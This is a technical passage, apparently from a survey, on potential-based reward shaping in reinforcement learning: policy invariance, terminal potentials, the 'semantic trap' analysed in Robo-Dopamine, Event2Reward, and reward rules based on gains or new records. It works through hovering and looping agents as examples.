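An agent that stays at the same stage receives γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ. For the hoverer at the third subgoal this is −0.075 per step, whereas the level reward gave it 0.75. If it hovered forever, the total penalty, discounted to when hovering began, would be 0.075/(1 − 0.9) = 0.75, which equals the potential it had built up. A higher discount factor makes the penalty per step smaller, but the total stays the same because later penalties count for more.

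The looper receives −0.3 when it loses the third subgoal and 0.175 when it regains it, for a discounted total of −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.175 = −0.1425. Hovering for two steps gives the same total, −0.075 − 0.9 × 0.075 = −0.1425. A loop ends at the potential Φ where it began, so the discounted sum over n steps telescopes to (γⁿ − 1)Φ, regardless of what happens in between. In an earlier experiment, a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away learned to ride in circles.

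Some designers use negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal. An agent that goes around a loop then earns positive shaping reward if γ is below 1, but this doesn't raise its return. From a state with Φ = −1, the agent receives shaping rewards worth 1 over the rest of the episode, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, a two-step loop gives it 0.19 of this now and leaves 0.81 for later.

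Only the task reward makes finishing worthwhile. The penalties for hovering aren't enough, because with a terminal potential of 0, the finisher loses 0.75 in shaping reward on its last step, which cancels its earlier gains.

### Adding to a reward or replacing it

Suppose the task reward is 1 for matching the fourth subgoal and 0 otherwise. With shaping, the finisher receives 0.225, 0.2, 0.175 and finally 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Its return is 0.729, the same as without shaping, but it now receives a reward at every step. The hoverer and the looper each have a return of 0.

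Adding a progress term as shaping does not repair a level reward that has led to hovering. In the standard example, every return would stay the same and the hoverer would still earn the most, even if the potential were multiplied by ten. The theorem implies that shaping preserves whatever behaviour the existing reward favours, which here is hovering. Shaping might even help the agent learn to hover sooner. The designer has to replace the level reward with something that defines success.

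Bahrpeyma separates methods that add to a task reward from methods that replace it, and applies the invariance theorem only to the first kind. Most of the video-matching systems discussed so far use the match with a video as the agent's only reward, so they have no separate task reward whose best policies the theorem could preserve.

The distinction also affects how accurate the match has to be. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko ask a small vision language model to compare pairs of images and choose the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, used such a score as the reward itself, so errors in the score could change what the agent learned to do. Müller and Kudenko use it as a potential, alongside a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Errors can then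 slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best, so a smaller and less accurate model is good enough. However, the system needs some way to detect success.

### The potential at the end of the episode

If a designer removes the task reward and keeps only shaping with a terminal potential of 0, every policy has a return of −Φ₀. In the standard example, that return is 0 for the finisher, the hoverer, the looper and an arm that never moves. The agent still receives rewards and penalties along the way, but their total doesn't favour any behaviour.

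The terminal potential must be 0 for the theorem to hold, as Grześ (2017) shows with a counterexample in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1.

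Grześ had previously suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one step. In the standard example, the finisher would keep 0.547 from its first three steps and the hoverer would keep 0.101. Setting the terminal potential to 0 works. Without discounting, any other constant shared by all endings would also work, but with discounting, a positive constant would favour shorter episodes.

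The rule also applies when time runs out. The hoverer's episode ends at step 20 in a state that would not end it at step 10, and the potential of that final state has to count as 0. If a programmer sets the potential to 0 only on success, shaping alone gives the finisher a return of 0 and the hoverer a return of 0.091, so hovering again earns more.

The designer can also keep the terminal potential on purpose. The return is then γ^T · Φ(end) − Φ(start). In the standard example, this is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656 for the finisher and 0.9²⁰ × 0.75 = 0.091 for the hoverer. The looper, which has two subgoals matched when time runs out, gets 0.061. The table compares these options.

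| Reward | Finisher | Hoverer | Looper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, no shaping | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for success, plus shaping with terminal potential 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Level reward, plus shaping with terminal potential 0 | 2.04 | 5.86 | 5.05 |
| Shaping alone, terminal potential 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping alone, potential 0 on success but kept when time runs out | 0 | 0.091 | 0.061 |
| Shaping alone, terminal potential always kept | 0.656 | 0.091 | 0.061 |

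Keeping the terminal potential gives the agent the task of matching as much of the demonstration as possible by the end of the episode, and doing so quickly. It affects the return in the same way as a single reward of γΦ(end) on the last step. The shaping is no longer neutral, because it determines which policy is best. Whether the task is a good one depends on how well the match represents success.

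The finisher's large lead also depends on the episode ending at step 4. If the episode continued to step 20 and the finisher held the fourth subgoal, its return would drop to 0.122, against the hoverer's 0.091. It would get the same return by first matching the fourth subgoal at step 20, so finishing sooner would bring no benefit.

In an episode that continues, keeping the potential also makes the agent as cautious as the level reward did. If a failed final push would permanently erase all progress, the agent should again try it only when the chance of success is above 0.75, because its return is proportional to its degree of match at step 20.

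Another problem is that an agent can gain by ending an episode deliberately. Suppose a fall ends the episode, but the three matched subgoals still count. An agent that falls at step 4 gets 0.9⁴ × 0.75 = 0.492. If the fourth subgoal takes four steps instead of one, an agent that completes it finishes at step 7 and gets 0.9⁷ = 0.478, which is less than it would get by falling.

The designer can prevent this by keeping the potential when an episode ends in success and setting it to 0 for every other ending, including a fall or running out of time. An episode then earns γ^T if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to a success reward of γ plus correctly shaped progress rewards, so the theorem applies again.

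### Paying each word of a sentence

For comparison, a translation program trained by reinforcement learning writes one word at a time, but the usual reward is a score for the finished sentence. One such score, BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases the sentence shares with a human translation. A single score at the end gives the program little information about which words were good.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, instead calculated the score after every word and rewarded each word with the change in score. If the score starts at 0 and four words take it to 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.5, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the final score of 0.5.

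The method uses no discounting, so γ is 1. It can be described as a progress reward that keeps its terminal potential, because its rewards add up to the final score. It can also be described as ordinary shaping with a terminal potential of 0, added to a task reward equal to the final score. In the example, the last word receives the final score of 0.5 minus the previous potential of 0.2, which is 0.3 under both descriptions.

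The total return is therefore exactly what the designer wanted to maximise. For a robot rewarded for matching a video, this is true only if a full match means that it has done the task. Without discounting, the robot would also have no reason to finish early, because it would get 1 for matching all four subgoals before time ran out, however long it hovered first.

Bahrpeyma uses the term "redistribution" for a related approach that spreads a final score over the words of a text. This changes only the timing of the rewards, not their total for the episode.

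### How fast the agent learns

Neutral shaping doesn't change which policies are best, so the reason to use it is to find a good one sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that it has exactly the same effect as a particular choice of starting Q-value estimates.

The proof concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The error is the target minus the old estimate.

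Suppose two learners have the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in each state s. If the first step goes from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped learner's error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The unshaped learner's error is the same, because its target is r + γΦ(s′) and its old estimate is Φ(s). Both estimates therefore change by the same amount and stay Φ(s) apart. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

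The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners will also act alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates. Most common methods do this, including picking the best-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. In the standard example, shaping by k/4 has the same effect as giving the agent an initial estimate of 0.75 for any state with three matched subgoals, which experience then gradually corrects.

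This equivalence also explains Grześ's rule for terminal states. The value of a terminal state is 0 by definition because nothing happens after the episode ends, so the potential has no starting estimate to change there.

For a small task whose estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends choosing better starting values instead of changing the rewards. That is harder with a neural network, because changing its estimate for one state can change its estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to such networks.

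Wiewiora also warns that a poor potential can slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Overly high estimates encourage the agent to try everything, and the time then grows only polynomially in environments without randomness. With a reward of 1 for success and one step per subgoal, k/4 is too low at every stage. It gives 0 at the start, where the true value is 0.729, and 0.75 after three subgoals, where the true value is 1. Starting every estimate at 0 would be even more pessimistic.

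Even an ideal potential may not ensure fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko tested an agent in a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential. Every correct move therefore earned 0 and every mistake earned a negative reward. The agent learned quickly when all its value estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had not learned to solve the task efficiently after 100,000 steps.

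Early in training, the agent can spend a long time hovering at the third subgoal even though the best policy is to finish. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for a non-final step only if its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, which is −0.1 when γ = 0.9 and Q₀ = −1. Hovering at the third subgoal gives a reward of −0.075, so the agent's estimate for staying there rises. Its estimates for untried actions remain at −1, so it tends to stay until it tries something else at random.

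Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) changes the reward for each step by b, except for the last step of the episode. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the usual task reward per step. In the example, r is 0 and b is −0.1, so the potentials go up by 1. Hovering at the third subgoal then earns −0.175, which is below the threshold.

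They tested this in another grid world, with initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1. When the task reward came only at the goal, the agent needed the recommended value of b to learn to reach the goal efficiently within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the recommended value again worked best, but results varied widely between runs. In some runs the agent learned quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where time had once run out, because the large shift had made any ending, including a failure, look attractive.

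The remedy also worked with neural networks on two classic control tasks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill and every step gives a reward of -1, b = 1 gave the best results, which is consistent with the formula for estimates that start near 0. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, values of b at or below 0 helped, while positive values led to very poor performance.

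A long demonstration creates a further problem for the count. With m subgoals and Φ = k/m, going from k to k + 1 matched subgoals earns (γ(k + 1) − k)/m. At γ = 0.9, this reward is positive for the first nine subgoals, zero for the tenth, and negative for every one after that, although staying still would earn even less. At γ = 0.99, the reward reaches zero at the hundredth subgoal. If each video frame is a subgoal, the agent could lose reward for most of its correct steps. Finishing remains the best policy when there is a reward for success, but an agent whose value estimates start at 0 will at first prefer untried actions over the correct one.

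Müller and Kudenko describe the same difficulty for any potential that can rise in small steps. They write that the errors occur where a positive potential is small, near the start of an episode, but their own inequality implies that they occur where it is large, near the end. They suggest a potential that grows exponentially. A step forward then always earns a positive shaping reward if each subgoal multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, or about 1.11 at γ = 0.9. In long demonstrations, however, the early subgoals earn very little. With a factor of 1.12 per subgoal, the potential grows more than 70,000-fold between the first subgoal and the hundredth.

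## Progress differences without the discount factor: the Robo-Dopamine analysis

In a long demonstration, potential-based shaping can penalize a correct step. Leaving out γ avoids this. The agent then receives

Φ(next) − Φ(current)

and each newly matched subgoal out of m earns exactly 1/m, however many came before it.

This is the simplest kind of progress reward, and it is common. The humanoid that changes a light bulb in *Fiatlux* learns from such rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe an early imitation method that uses changes in estimated closeness to the goal as rewards, and several newer models that directly predict the change between two images. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also omits the discount correction from its automatically generated rewards, and therefore does not claim policy invariance for them.

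*Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up invariance. Its potential reaches 1 exactly when the agent passes the task's final check, and the agent's reward is the plain change in that potential. A failed attempt that nearly finished the task can therefore earn more than one that made no progress, but any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. Discounting stops the intermediate potentials from cancelling completely, and the remainder can favour hovering.

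### How Robo-Dopamine measures progress

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed warning about this remainder. Its system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to estimate how far a robot has got with a task. The model receives a description of the task, pictures of the task's start and completed state, and two sets of camera images, "before" and "after". It outputs the progress gained or lost between the two sets as a percentage from −100 to 100.

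To make the training labels, people marked the key moments in each recording. Software then took the same number of frames from every stretch between two key moments and spaced the progress values evenly across them, so a slow stretch counts for no more than a quick one. The percentages express a gain as a share of the progress still to be made, and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 is +50 per cent, and going back is −33 per cent. Progress calculated from a chain of these predictions always stays between 0 and 1, whereas errors in a chain of plain differences could add up and push it outside that range. The training set has 35 million pairs from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video. It includes pairs in which almost nothing changes, labelled 0, to teach the model that a robot that stays put is making no progress.

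During an attempt, the system estimates progress in three ways. It adds the latest predicted change to the previous estimate, compares the current images with the start, and compares them with the goal. Φ is the average of the three estimates. An optional check gives less weight to an update when the comparisons with the start and the goal disagree, which tends to happen in situations unlike the training data. Tan and colleagues adapt the model to a new task by training it further on a single demonstration.

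### The semantic trap

Tan and colleagues argue that rewarding the plain change in Φ leads to a "semantic trap", in which the agent reaches a state with high progress and stays there instead of finishing. Their proof rearranges the discounted sum of the rewards. A shorter route to the same result starts from a formula in which Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping reward into two parts:

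γΦ(next) − Φ(current) = [Φ(next) − Φ(current)] − (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The plain difference is therefore the proper shaping reward plus a small level reward, (1 − γ)Φ(next). Over T steps, the shaping rewards telescope to γ^T · Φ_T − Φ₀. Adding the level rewards and collecting the two terms that contain Φ_T gives

return = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γ^(T−2)Φ_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1)Φ_T

Dropping the discount factor therefore brings back the level reward with a weight of 1 − γ, which is 0.1 in the standard example. The hoverer's return is a tenth of its level return of 5.86, plus the 0.091 it gets from proper shaping with the terminal potential kept, for a total of 0.678. The finisher's return is a tenth of 2.04 plus 0.656, or 0.860.

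Proper shaping would take 0.075 from the hoverer at each step from 4 to 20. Leaving out γ removes this penalty, so hovering has value here even though the hoverer receives 0 at each of those steps.

Tan and colleagues then let T go to infinity. The last term vanishes and Φ₀ is the same for every policy, so only the discounted sum of the levels depends on the policy. They conclude that the agent will stagnate at high progress rather than complete the task. In the abstract of the published version, *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, they also claim that unsound shaping often leads to this trap.

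The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the task goes on for ever, an agent that maximises the sum of the levels should move on from 0.75 to 1, because 1 is the highest level. A finisher that holds the fourth subgoal for ever has a return of 0.860, while a hoverer that holds the third has 0.678.

If success ends the episode, T is 4 for the finisher, and the last term can't be dropped because it contributes 0.729 of the finisher's 0.860. Without it, the finisher would have only 0.131 and would appear to lose. Whether or not success ends the episode, finishing wins by 0.182, which is the 0.25 reward for the fourth subgoal, discounted to step 4.

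### When an ending counts as zero

Hovering can beat finishing if the designer uses plain differences but also sets the potential of every ending to 0, as proper shaping does. The finisher's potential then drops from 0.75 to 0 on its last step, so it loses 0.75 and receives only the success reward, R. The hoverer also loses 0.75 when time runs out, but only at step 20, where the discount weight is small.

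| Reward | Finisher | Hoverer | Looper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, last potential kept | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.566 |
| Plain difference, every ending counts as 0 | 0.131 | 0.576 | 0.498 |
| The same, plus a success reward R | 0.131 + 0.729R | 0.576 | 0.498 |

The finisher now beats the hoverer only if R is above about 0.61. With R = 0.7, an agent that keeps track of time can do better than both by holding the third subgoal until step 19 and finishing at step 20, which gives 0.671, compared with 0.641 for finishing at once. Finishing at once is better than waiting only if R exceeds 0.75, the potential that the agent gives up when the episode ends. With the usual success reward of 1, finishing at once is the best choice, giving 0.860 compared with 0.711 for waiting.

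The next table shows what happens as γ approaches 1. The last column gives the value R must exceed for the finisher to beat the hoverer when every ending counts as 0.

| γ | Finisher, last potential kept | Hoverer, last potential kept | Finisher's lead | R needed if endings count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.182 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.735 | 0.235 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.743 | 0.243 | 0.11 |
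| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.749 | 0.249 | 0.01 |

With the last potential kept, the finisher's lead grows towards 0.25, the full reward for the last subgoal. The last column falls because the hoverer's final loss of 0.75 comes only 16 steps after the finisher's, and a γ close to 1 hardly reduces it in that time. If the hoverer's loss comes n steps later, the finisher comes out ahead only if R exceeds 0.75(1 − γⁿ), which is 0.745 at γ = 0.99 and n = 500. A higher γ thus helps little if episodes are also much longer. At any γ, an agent that tracks time still gains from waiting if R is below 0.75, although it gains less as γ rises.

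### Cost and risk

In their main text, Tan and colleagues also describe the trap as a preference for a safe but unfinished state over a risky attempt to complete the task. This version of the argument is sound even if the last potential is kept and there is no separate success reward.

If a failed final push would permanently erase all progress, then, as before, the agent should try it only when q, the chance of success, is above 0.75, because it gains 0.25 if the push succeeds and loses 0.75 if it fails. A γ closer to 1 doesn't lower this threshold.

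Smaller failures matter less. If a failed push only dislodges the third subgoal, and the arm regains it one step later, the net loss is 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025. The push is then worth trying if q is above 9 per cent, or above 1 per cent at γ = 0.99.

An ordinary penalty can also cancel the finisher's advantage. If the designer penalizes the use of force, the last push isn't worth making when its penalty exceeds 0.25. In a demonstration with a hundred subgoals, completing the last one adds only 0.01 to the reward, so any penalty above that would be enough.

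An ablation in *FlowDPG* (2026), which removed one component at a time, suggests that weak incentives near the end of a stage are a practical problem. A real robot had to open a case, handle the pod inside and put the case away. With a progress reward but no bonus for completing each stage, the learned values were not clearly higher for finishing a stage than for hovering near its end. Stage coverage was 76 per cent in that setup, 80 per cent with the bonus but no progress reward, and 60 per cent with neither. These results concern the size of the reward for finishing, not the missing γ.

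### The rule that Robo-Dopamine uses

To avoid the trap, Tan and colleagues put γ back and add a success reward:

r = success reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

The success reward is 1 once the estimated progress reaches 0.95, and 0 before that.

Robo-Dopamine's proof of policy invariance again assumes that episodes never end, and its formula makes no exception for the last step. If the episode ends at success and the potential stays at 1, the finisher in the standard example gets 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385, while the hoverer gets 0.091. The formula therefore favours finishing in this case, rather than being neutral.

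The success reward is a bigger concern because it comes from the same progress model. If the model outputs 0.96 when the plug is almost in its socket, the agent receives the success reward for an unfinished task, and no shaping rule can correct that.

In a separate test, Tan and colleagues used the model to classify 180 real attempts as successful, partly successful or failed. It classified 92.8 per cent correctly, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-5. That is a good result for a progress model, but an agent that trains for hundreds of attempts may find and exploit the remaining errors.

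### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues compared their rewards with a reward for success alone on ten simulated tasks and eight real ones, including inserting a block, completing a circuit and folding a towel. They also trained robots by imitation alone, using 50 demonstrations. The table gives the final success rates and the number of attempts each method needed to reach 80 per cent of its own final rate.

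| Training | Success, simulated | Attempts, simulated | Success, real | Attempts, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the robots learned faster but ended up about equally good, as one would expect from neutral shaping. On the real robots, final success also rose. This is consistent with the theory, because shaping can raise success when training is too short to find the best policy. People also stepped in to correct unsafe movements during the real training.

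In one recorded attempt, someone moved the target board while the robot was approaching it with a block. The robot missed, the progress estimate dropped sharply, and the robot realigned the block and inserted it. A progress reward needs this kind of drop, because an estimate that stayed high would not penalize the miss.

The full system averaged 85.0 per cent on the three real tasks used for the ablations. Using only one of the three progress estimates lowered this to between 62.5 and 70.0 per cent, and skipping the adaptation to a demonstration lowered it to 63.2. Removing "policy-invariant reward shaping" caused the largest drop, to 41.3 per cent. Tan and colleagues report that robots without this shaping reached "good-enough" states and stagnated, which they take as confirmation of the semantic trap.

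This is the closest either Robo-Dopamine or its later competitor Event2Reward comes to testing the reward rule alone, but Tan and colleagues don't say which reward replaced the shaped one or whether the robots still received the success reward.

Leaving out γ would have changed little by itself. On the real robots, γ was 0.98, so the two rules differ by at most 0.02 per step. If the success reward of 1 remained, finishing from a progress of 0.75 would still earn at least 0.25 more than staying there forever, even if progress were counted as 0 at every ending. Robots could stagnate under such a reward if finishing was risky or the progress estimates were wrong. They could also stagnate if the replacement was a level reward or had no success reward. The experiment shows that the reward scheme mattered a great deal, but not that the missing γ caused the stagnation.

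### The second version

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changes several of these details. It uses the environment's success reward and sets the potential of the terminal state to 0. It also gives the progress model images from earlier in the attempt, and includes this history and the previous estimates in the state. The full system succeeded in 86.8 per cent of simulated attempts and 71 of 80 real insertions.

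Failures also have negative potentials. An empty grasp at a point where a successful attempt would be 60 per cent complete has a potential of −0.6, so the agent receives a large penalty for making this mistake. But if the episode ends there, the potential goes from −0.6 to 0, and the agent receives a reward of 0.6 on the last step. This doesn't make failing worthwhile over the whole episode, but it can mislead an agent early in training.

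Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw such an effect in a grid world with lava, where potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. A potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training, although dying was never the best policy.

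### Event2Reward

Even with the right formula, an agent can receive a positive reward for a mistake if the progress estimate rises when it should fall. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the usual training labels. When a model is trained on successful demonstrations, the progress label is typically the share of the video that has elapsed, so the labels only increase. If a robot drops a cup and keeps moving, the model's estimate may keep rising.

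Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, most of them failures. When a robot drops a cup, it has clearly lost progress, but it's hard to say how much. Annotators therefore marked when progress stalled, when the robot lost it, and whether the robot regained it, without assigning percentages.

The model still learns its scale from the timing of successful demonstrations, but training now also penalizes estimates that contradict the marked events. After a loss that the robot never recovers from, the estimate should be at least 0.1 lower than before. During a stall, it should stay within 0.02 of its earlier value.

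The agent receives the task reward plus properly discounted shaping rewards based on these estimates. The potential is set to 0 whenever an episode ends, including when it reaches the time limit. The simulator or a human judge provides the success signal, not the progress model.

The simulated experiments used four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. The comparison included Robo-Dopamine's progress model and Robometer, another learned model, which is trained partly on comparisons between whole attempts. The table gives the final success rates as percentages.

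| Source of shaping reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, success reward only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

All three learned models used the same shaping formula, so it can't explain the differences between them. On two of the four groups, Robo-Dopamine and Robometer did no better than the success reward alone. The test is less fair to Robo-Dopamine, which adapted to each task from one demonstration and used only the comparison with the start. The other two models each adapted to a group of ten tasks from 200 recordings, including failures.

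Nie and colleagues allowed 30 minutes of training on real robots. On three precise insertion tasks, average success was 60.0 per cent with Event2Reward, 37.8 per cent with Robometer and 23.3 per cent with the success reward alone. On three easier tasks, such as stacking bowls, the averages were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 per cent, respectively.

A more controlled experiment on four of the LIBERO-10 tasks varied only the progress model's training. With labels based on time alone, the agents' success rate averaged over training was 19.6 per cent. Adding the marked events raised it to 36.7 per cent, while adding comparisons between whole attempts left it almost unchanged at 19.4 per cent. Training the progress model on the events alone gave 8.3 per cent. That model usually got the direction of change right, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping rewards were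 almost zero.

Even the best model often missed a loss of progress. Nie and colleagues took recordings in which a robot permanently lost progress and compared later estimates with the one from just before the loss. The later estimate was lower in 42 per cent of comparisons with time labels alone, and in 54 per cent with the events added. The benefit of the large collection of recordings is also uncertain. On the Object tasks, skipping training on this collection but still adapting the model to the tasks lowered average success during training by 3.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

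None of these experiments keeps the progress model fixed and removes only γ. The effect could be larger than the change in reward at a single step suggests. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, γ is 0.998 and an episode can last 520 steps. With plain differences, a robot that stays at a progress of 0.75 would avoid a penalty of 0.0015 per step. Over 500 steps, this adds up to about 0.47 after discounting, nearly half of the success reward. The robot would then have a reason to wait if trying to finish might ruin its work, though it should still finish at once if it could do so reliably.

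## Paying only for gains, or only for new records

A robot that drops a stick loses progress, and the designer has to decide what that loss should cost. The simplest rule rewards every gain in the match and ignores every loss:

r = max(0, m_t − m_(t−1))

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used an early rule of this kind in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their program first had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. It was penalized only for falling during the first task and needed about 500 falls to learn to balance, according to Randløv's (1998) Danish article on that task, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*. In the second task, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

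Suppose the circle is 60 metres across. On each lap the bicycle comes about 60 metres closer to the goal, is rewarded for that, and then rides the same distance away without penalty. After 17 laps it has collected more reward, before discounting, than it would by riding straight to the goal. The direct route gives reward faster, but only for a kilometre.

The same thing happens in the standard example. The finisher gains 0.25 at each of its four steps, for a return of 0.86. The looper gains 0.25 at each of its first three steps and again at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 19, for a return of 1.38. An agent that can drop all three subgoals at once gains at three out of every four steps, for a return of 1.73.

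A reward for success can outweigh this, but the size needed depends on γ. Finishing at once gives a higher return than going round the loop first only if the reward exceeds 0.93 at γ = 0.9, or about 12.2 at γ = 0.99.

### Two ways to remove the profit

The first remedy is to penalize losses. If the agent receives −0.25 for losing the third subgoal and 0.25 for regaining it one step later, the discounted total is −0.25 + 0.225, so the loop slightly lowers its return. A smaller penalty is enough only if it is at least γ times the reward for the gain.

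The second is to reward only new records. Let M_t be the highest match so far in the episode. The reward is then

r = M_t − M_(t−1)

This reward is zero unless the match exceeds its earlier maximum. The looper earns 0.68 for its first three steps and nothing afterwards, as does the hoverer.

| Reward | Finisher | Hoverer | Looper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 0.860 | 0.678 | 1.381 |
| Gains minus losses | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.566 |
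| New records only | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

RARM uses a rule of this kind, and so does the reward that stopped the robot arm from hovering during its lift.

A reward for new records is also a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to the running maximum M. ORCA's coverage contains the same kind of running maximum. As with any other potential, policy invariance also requires the discount factor in the difference, a terminal potential of 0 and a task reward.

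The record has to be part of the state, just as the count of matched subgoals does. When the gripper is empty and next to the stick, grasping the stick earns 0.25 if the arm has never held it, and nothing if the arm has already carried it to the bottle and dropped it. The state must also include the current match, because the agent can't determine from the record alone whether it is still holding the stick.

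### What a record payment gives up

Under the record rule, an agent that matches three subgoals and then destroys all of them keeps everything it has earned. This is an advantage if only success matters. If the reward is gains minus losses, a final push that might erase all progress is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 0.75. Under the record rule, failure doesn't reduce the reward, so the push is worth trying at any chance above zero, as it would be if only success were rewarded.

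Rewarding only new records is a disadvantage when the agent has to recover lost progress. Suppose the arm has dropped the stick and needs three steps to get back to where it was and one more to finish. The record rule rewards only the last step, which is worth 0.18 after discounting. Rewarding gains and penalizing losses would give a discounted total of 0.86 for the four steps. If each movement carries an effort penalty of 0.06, the discounted penalty for four steps is 0.21, so under the record rule the agent does better by giving up.

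The learning signal is also weaker, even in the version that preserves the best policies. Losing the third subgoal gives an immediate reward of −0.3 when the potential is the current match, but only −0.075, the same as standing still, when the potential is the record. With the record, the agent can learn that dropping the stick was a mistake only from what happens later.

Rewarding only new records is also sensitive to false readings. If the true match is 0.5 and a bad camera frame makes it look like 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 and keeps it. It then gets no reward for real progress until the match passes 0.9, so in the standard example it would get nothing for the third subgoal. Rewarding gains and subtracting losses would take the 0.4 back at the next step. Rewarding gains alone would be worst, since it would reward every such error.

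### Checkpoints in a game video

The checkpoint reward of Aytar and colleagues is an early example of rewarding only new records along a demonstration. Only the next two checkpoints can earn the reward of 0.5, so the number of collected checkpoints never falls and no checkpoint is rewarded twice. Their videos ran at about 15 frames per second with a checkpoint every sixteenth frame, so a ten-minute video has roughly 560 checkpoints and a total reward of at most about 280.

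In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player fetches a key and then walks back to the start. The walk back would count as a loss under a reward for distance from the start, but the checkpoints follow the order of the video, so it counts as further progress.

A checkpoint matches if the network gives it and the agent's screen a similarity score above 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. The network learned from three other videos of each game by predicting how far apart in time two frames were, or a frame and a snippet of sound. When Aytar and colleagues compared raw pixels instead, the agent made some progress in *Private Eye* and none in the other two games.

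| Game | Best earlier agent in their comparison | Average person | Checkpoints only | Checkpoints plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,660 | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| *Pitfall!* | 57 | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| *Private Eye* | 42,457 | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

These are strong results for a reward that doesn't use the score. But they don't test the record rule, because no agent in the comparison could collect the same checkpoint more than once.

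The rule also ties the agent closely to the demonstrator's route. An agent that skips one checkpoint earns 0.5 less. If it takes a shortcut past several, it earns nothing more until it goes back, because only the next two checkpoints count. Adding the game score raised the result by more than half in *Montezuma's Revenge* and by 40 per cent in *Pitfall!*, so following the video was not quite the same task as scoring well.

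A year later, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used no human demonstration. Its program stores the game states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It then learns from the best of its own attempts. The program outperformed earlier methods that had learned from human play.

### One-off bonuses

Many designers give a fixed bonus the first time an agent reaches a milestone, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. This rewards new records, with progress measured on a very short list of subgoals. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a one-time bonus prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but can still change which route it prefers.

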